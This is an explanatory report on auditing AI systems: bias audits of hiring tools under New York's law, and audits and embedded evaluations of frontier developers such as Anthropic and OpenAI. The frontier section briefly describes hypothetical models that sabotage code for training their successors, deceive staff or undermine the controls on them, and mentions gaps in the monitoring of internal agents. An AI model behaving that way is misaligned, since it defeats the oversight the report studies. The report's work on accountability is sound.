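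Suppose a vendor pools data on 20,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. One small employer contributes 1,000 of them. This employer sets a high cut-off and selects 150 of 500 people from group A and 75 of 500 from group B. The other employers select 50 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 0.50 |
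| Other employers | 4,750 of 9,500 (50%) | 4,560 of 9,500 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Pooled audit | 4,900 of 10,000 (49%) | 4,635 of 10,000 (46%) | 0.95 |

The small employer can post the pooled ratio of 0.95 on its website even though its own ratio is 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, which they call silent duplicates. Reports from JetBlue and Pfizer, among others, seemed to share results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. Pooling, which the rule allows, may explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume that the figures JetBlue posts come from its own data.

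If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The summary must include the reason and the source of the test data. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type of data in another 9 percent.

Test data can be useful if the auditor runs it through the real tool, for example by submitting pairs of invented CVs. But some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so in a large sample the impact ratios will be close to 1, however the tool would have scored real applicants. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

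Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who work with New York's hiring law. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that research, auditors had serious trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law leaves so much room for interpretation that bad actors could cherry-pick their data. The law does not specify what access an auditor must have, so an auditor whose client or vendor refuses to hand over records can do little except turn down the work.

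### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have not published an audit. For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent). Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for longer, found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

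The student survey can't show whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, or use one but give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the law permits, or posted their audits where the students didn't find them. Others may have broken the law, for instance by commissioning an audit and keeping it secret. In each case, an outsider finds no audit on the employer's website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they can count the employers that visibly complied but not those that broke the law.

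The narrow definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues, who also analysed public comments on the draft rules, found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with low ratios could help the plaintiffs. Employers with poor results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. This may be one reason the published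 ratios look good, and it means they probably aren't representative of hiring tools in general.

### How the city enforced the law

Only an agency with legal powers can find out which of the employers that published no audit should have done so, but DCWP relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

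In December 2025 State Comptroller DiNapoli, who had found gaps in the state's oversight of its own AI, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. About hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

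DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DiNapoli's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these, and one company could account for several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Still, the difference between 1 and 17 is hard to explain unless DCWP's review was superficial. DCWP could have used its workbook for such investigations and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither.

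Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have missed the larger problem of employers that ignored the law completely. DCWP had taken the companies from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of DiNapoli's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, track each complaint to its conclusion, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Their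 firm would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

DCWP declined other recommendations that are at least as important. It would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process to look for violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations DiNapoli's auditors had found, though it might review some of them. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. DiNapoli's office concluded that the law allows such investigations and that DCWP rarely conducted them.

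The agency has changed considerably in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

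These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, which affect many more people. It would be a clear sign of change if DCWP started questioning employers that have published nothing, asking them which tools they use and how much weight they give each one.

### Questions to ask about a published audit

Auditors and vendors sometimes describe audit results much too confidently. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

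Suppose a retailer posts a similar summary. In March 2026 an independent auditor examined its CV-scoring tool, using data on 40,000 applicants to several employers. The auditor left out another 25,000 people whose sex or race was unknown. Every impact ratio was above 0.8, and the tool "passed". A reader could ask the following questions, most of which apply equally to audits of other kinds of system.

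| Question | What the summary contains | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which system did the auditor examine? | A CV-scoring tool | The version, the jobs it covers, and whether the retailer has changed it since March |
| Whose data did the auditor use? | 40,000 applicants to several employers | How many applied to this retailer, and separate results for them |
| Whom did the auditor leave out? | 25,000 of 65,000 people, or 38% | How the tool scored them, and the range of possible ratios |
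| Does the measure match the real decision? | Share of each group above the median score | Ratios at the cut-off the retailer uses to choose whom to interview |
| How many people are behind each ratio? | Nothing | The number in every group, including any group too small for a ratio |
| What could the auditor examine? | Nothing | Whether she could test the tool herself or only received a spreadsheet |
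| Who paid her, and for what else? | "Independent" | Her client, her fee, and any other work for the retailer or vendor |
| What did the tool have to do to pass? | "Passed" | The threshold, who set it, and whether they did so before seeing the results |
| Who is responsible for the results? | Nothing | The name of the person who read them and what that person decided |

The question about missing people is a good place to start because a reader can often answer it without the retailer's help. Suppose 5,000 of the 40,000 applicants belong to one group, and half of them score above the median, the same share as in the highest-scoring group. The published ratio is then 1.00. With 25,000 people missing, Gerchick and colleagues' method gives a possible range of 0.17 to 1.83.

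## Auditing the companies that build the most capable models

An auditor of a frontier developer, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that builds the most capable general-purpose models, has to examine the organisation as well as the model. These companies keep many versions of each model, use some of them in their own work before release, and decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to sell. A bias audit under New York's hiring law is too narrow to cover this, because it examines one tool used for one type of job.

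### Why testing the model is not enough

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this misses serious risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers can use it. Suppose a developer has a new model write code for training its successor, and the model inserts a fault in March. An evaluator who tests the first model in September may find nothing wrong, because the damage is in the successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. These reasons are sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and was seeking a place inside the developers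 when it published the paper.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already found faults of this kind. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them. In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

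*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product and overlook an internal research tool with wider permissions, or approve a chatbot that the company changes a week later by connecting it to email or loosening a filter. Components that each pass their own tests may also fail in combination. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but carry it out when other software splits the work into many small steps.

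The auditor may also find excellent security around the public service but miss weak protection on the servers that hold the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

One proposal would have auditors examine these companies' models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware matters because records of how a company used its chips could reveal a large training run that it never disclosed.

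### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a whole company can be shallow or deep, and readers need to know which it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor leaves unchecked | Example of a conclusion |
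|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Whether the company's statements are true, its practice matches its documents, and it has undisclosed systems | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; output probabilities, samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Whether the parts she didn't sample are similar, and whether the company is actively deceiving her | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model |
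| AAL-3, high | Several years; the internals of every model, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Whether the monitoring itself works, and whether at least one auditor is honest and competent | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware | Whether someone compromised the hardware before delivery, or knows a way to cheat that nobody foresaw | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

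Suppose, for example, that a developer promises that it never releases a model without its safety team's approval. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and asks a manager whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, she asks for the records of the last release and interviews the people who signed them. At AAL-3, she can follow the next release decision as it happens, and at AAL-4, she also checks whether somebody could have forged the records.

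Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-1 is achievable now and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected it to be practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets.

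They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They suggest that AAL-3 could become possible in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments begin soon. AAL-4 is intended for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. A company would have to pay repeatedly, because a conclusion about one version of a system may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit report to list the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse if any of those conditions changes.

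### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR's review of the automated research and development (R&D) section of the February 2026 report shows how an outsider can agree with a company's conclusion but reject the company's evidence for it.

Anthropic claimed that, for now, there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also argued that AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so a model that can't automate it probably can't automate research on, for example, biological weapons.

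The evidence for the first step was thin. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

Anthropic gave METR information that the public did not see. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this included the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. An earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report had also given METR five passages missing from the public version and written answers to more than two dozen questions.

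Employees surveyed had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 percent. Even a unanimous answer of "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low.

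Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only on answers that implied a high risk can move the result in only one direction. METR rated this a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

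Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their productivity, because of its own experiments with programmers.

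Two further objections concern the argument itself. Anthropic gave no explicit case for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It also considered only full automation. If a model ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could still accelerate dramatically and create the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader told only that METR agreed with the report would not know this.

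METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April 2026, about seven weeks after starting it. The original version covers the report as Anthropic published it, and the updated one allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Point | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold | Significant issue: one of the 16 never directly answered the question | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
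| The report left out that the survey allowed only "modest" improvements | Minor issue: this slightly overstates the result | Removed, because METR expected Anthropic to add the word |
| Weak survey, missing argument about other fields, focus on full automation | Significant issues | Unchanged |
| Risk is very low | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate | The same |

Publishing both versions was a good decision because readers can see which faults the company corrected under review and which remained. METR recommends the original version. If METR had published only the updated version, its summary would have recorded no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

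The review also had limits. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it did not do so and redacted nothing. Anthropic also let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way, which was a useful protection because people would have noticed if no review appeared. The conclusion does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. METR also relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide, which puts the review closest to AAL-1.

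### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. The two companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that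 Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has set out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

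| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Control of publication | METR decides; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce decides, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
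| Redaction | Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information; Transluce may disclose whether this affected its conclusions |
| Funding | No fee for METR's autumn assessment; free use of Anthropic's models | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing power, devices and workspace |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each member of the team. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

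The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because internal use is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived OpenAI's staff, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Like Transluce, Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of credible assessors, since nobody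 forced OpenAI to admit them.

A report already produced under Anthropic's arrangement shows how much redaction matters. On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. That is roughly 1,100 hours, a little over half the time the AstraZeneca audit took.

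METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is better placed to judge than any previous outsider, but although the public knows its conclusion, how uncertain it is, and that much of the evidence is missing, they can't check the reasoning.

An earlier example suggests what evaluators can still add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with any factor below two, including 1.2 as well as 1.97.

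New terms also take time to reach every project. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published another review of an Anthropic risk report, this time on the danger that models might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work earlier, saw only the internal version of the report, and were still subject to a veto. Anthropic made no redactions. METR's access can therefore vary between reports, so it helps to check the terms of each one.

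### The White House Accord

The American government has since asked six developers to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

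The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies, the White House published the following timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
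| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet the deadline for engaging an auditor by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

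The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an audit checks a company against stated criteria and the companies must hire their auditors a month before their internal standards are due. Each company will presumably write its own standards, so auditors could find that all six comply even if their safeguards differ greatly. The auditors could still do useful work if their contracts let them criticise the standards themselves. Before giving the companies much credit for hiring auditors, anyone judging the accord in 2027 should ask to see those contracts and check whether the auditors may publish their findings.

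According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as one to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could satisfy the pledge by having one model evaluated, without anyone examining the company's security or decisions.

### What the law requires

The laws that apply specifically to frontier developers also stop short of requiring an audit of the whole company.

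Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures taken to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in the risk assessment. Legislators considered requiring yearly audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement. A developer that used no outside evaluators could therefore comply by saying so, although this might embarrass the company.

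As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It also relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance with duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any of their models that pose a "systemic risk", in addition to doing their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find suitable evaluators.

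| Rule | Is outside assessment compulsory? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Describe its approach to third parties and disclose their part in each assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Have independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk |

The European requirement is for an evaluation rather than an audit, as those terms are used for hiring tools and loan models. An outside team could test a model thoroughly under the code and still not learn whether managers had ignored a warning from their own staff.

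### Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

Under all these arrangements, the developer still chooses who examines it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, largely defends this. It recognises three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's tests, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. But it supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, with developers deciding when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

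The Forum argues that few organisations can do this work well. It also argues that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, may require secret techniques, and won't give identical results because a model's answers vary. These are good reasons to plan an audit carefully and train more auditors, but weaker reasons to let the developer set the scope, since a company with something to hide would choose a narrow one.

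A company can also shop around for a sympathetic auditor. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts with fixed minimum terms for access, independence and reporting. They want auditors to be able to change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

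Someone other than management could also commission an audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should do so at least for the next report.

METR took no fee for its autumn assessment at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but both evaluators still depend on the companies for access. A company may not renew the arrangement if an evaluator publishes a harsh report, and an evaluator without access has little to offer its donors.

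Donations may not cover the cost either. One AAL-2 audit for each of the accord's six signatories would cost at least $6 million, based on an estimate by Brundage and colleagues. If AAL-3 oversight cost $4 million a year per company, the total would be $24 million a year. These very rich companies could easily cover this through fees, but auditors would then have a conflict of interest again.

The small number of clients makes that conflict hard to avoid. In other fields, an auditor's independence is commonly considered threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories and earned the same from each would get 16.7 percent of its fees from each client. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need clients elsewhere. They want the field to move away from having companies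 pay their auditors directly, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. One option would be for every developer to pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay the auditors it assigns.

Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

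A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto, which answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still stands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove them. METR can expose a problem, but someone else has to make Anthropic fix it.

The field is so small that social ties are hard to eliminate, and many of the people qualified to examine a frontier developer have worked at one or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, that other team members disclose any they have, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and its auditor. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

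The people who recommend auditing deserve the same scrutiny. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. His co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, and of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four assessors. Firms that sell audits, tests or insurance for AI stand to gain customers if audits become compulsory, just as developers stand to save money and avoid embarrassment if they don't. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but the claim that auditing will make developers safer still rests mainly on experience in other industries, and people with no stake in the market should test it.

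Auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials. In the meantime, evaluators can adopt a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and disclosure. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers will be able to compare those conditions with the standard, but no regulator will inspect the work.

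## Acting on what an audit finds

Usually only the organisation that runs an AI system can correct the faults an auditor finds. It has to grade each finding, assign it to someone, set a deadline, fix or withdraw the system, and test it again. It also has to tell the people affected, correct past decisions and publish the outcome. Organisations can easily neglect the steps that help people already harmed, because the system may be working properly by then.

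### From a finding to a tested fix

Suppose a city uses a model to look for overpaid benefits. On 1 September, an auditor reports that since January the model has treated one-off back pay as regular monthly income. Her sample included six people it had wrongly flagged. The city uses its audit trail to rerun every decision since January with the back pay counted correctly, and finds that 300 people were wrongly flagged. Caseworkers had cut the benefits of 170 of them by $100 a month, and another 80 had each repaid a supposed debt of $600. For the other 50, a caseworker noticed the mistake and took no money, but left the flag on file.

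The city should grade the finding by what the problem does to people, how easily they can recover, and how many it affects. Some of the people behind the three hundred wrong flags are losing money they need for food, so the finding belongs in the top grade even though the flags may be a tiny share of all claims. A confusing label on the caseworkers' screen might wait for the next release. The city should set the deadline for each grade before any audit starts, or managers will be tempted to argue for a lower grade to get more time.

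| Step | What the city does | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade and assign | Puts the finding in the top grade and names an owner | Head of benefits | 1 September |
| Stop the harm | Switches off the model and suspends the cuts | Head of benefits | 2 September |
| Tell people | Writes to all 300 | Payments manager | 10 September |
| Fix | Corrects how the model counts income | Supplier's lead engineer | 20 September |
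| Retest | Tests the new version on old and new claims | City audit office | 30 September |
| Correct past decisions | Restores benefits, refunds money and removes flags | Payments manager | 30 September |
| Publish | Reports the fault, the fix and the cases still open | Head of benefits | 31 October |

The retest needs new cases as well as the original 300, since an engineer could correct the results on the original cases without solving the general problem. If the audit office tries 300 new claims with back pay and finds no wrong flags, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate on such claims is below about 1 percent. It should also test ordinary claims. If the old version found 180 of 200 real overpayments and the new one finds only 150, the repair has created another fault, perhaps because the model now ignores too many kinds of income.

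If the new version fails or the supplier misses the deadline, the model stays off and caseworkers check claims by hand. The audit office, rather than the owner or the supplier, should decide when to close the finding.

### Repairing the 300 cases

If the city had only installed the corrected model, new applicants would have gotten the right result, but the 300 people would have been no better off, because the model's earlier answers had already passed into other systems.

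| People | Their position after the model is repaired | What would correct their cases |
|---|---|---|
| 170 with reduced benefits | Still lose $100 a month, because the payment system stores the cut | Full benefit from now on, plus the missing months |
| 80 who repaid a debt | Still $600 short | A refund |
| 50 with only a flag | Still look suspicious to anyone who opens the file | Removal of the flag, and notice to any department that received it |

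If the cuts had lasted five months on average, the city would owe $85,000 to the first group and $48,000 to the second, or $133,000 in total. Each further month would add $17,000. If the supplier trains a later model on past flags, that model may also learn the same mistake from the 300 uncorrected files.

The city should pay the refunds its records show it owes, without making people apply. Only about 40 percent of people responded to the notices in the Robodebt pilots. If the same share of the 250 people who lost money applied for a refund, 150 would get nothing. The city's letter should explain the mistake, state the amount and payment date, and tell people how to dispute the figure. It should also invite claims for other losses that the city can't calculate from its own files, such as late fees on rent.

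Checking the cases by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take one caseworker 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks. By 31 October, the city might report that it had corrected 288 cases and had not yet traced the other 12 people. The finding should stay open because of those 12 cases, even though the model passed its retest weeks earlier.

The opposite mistake is to correct individual cases and keep the faulty method, as happened with Robodebt.

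### Gender Shades and the retest

The best evidence that public audits can change products comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and people with darker skin. When tested in May 2017, all three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

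The auditors sent the companies their paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Service | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
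|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2018, but their results for darker-skinned women resembled those of the named companies a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each to keep up with the others.

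The comparison can't establish how much of the improvement the audit caused. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their progress is unknown. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50 percent that year, it would have fallen by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's did. The auditors also didn't choose the companies at random, and Buolamwini was assessing the effect of her own work.

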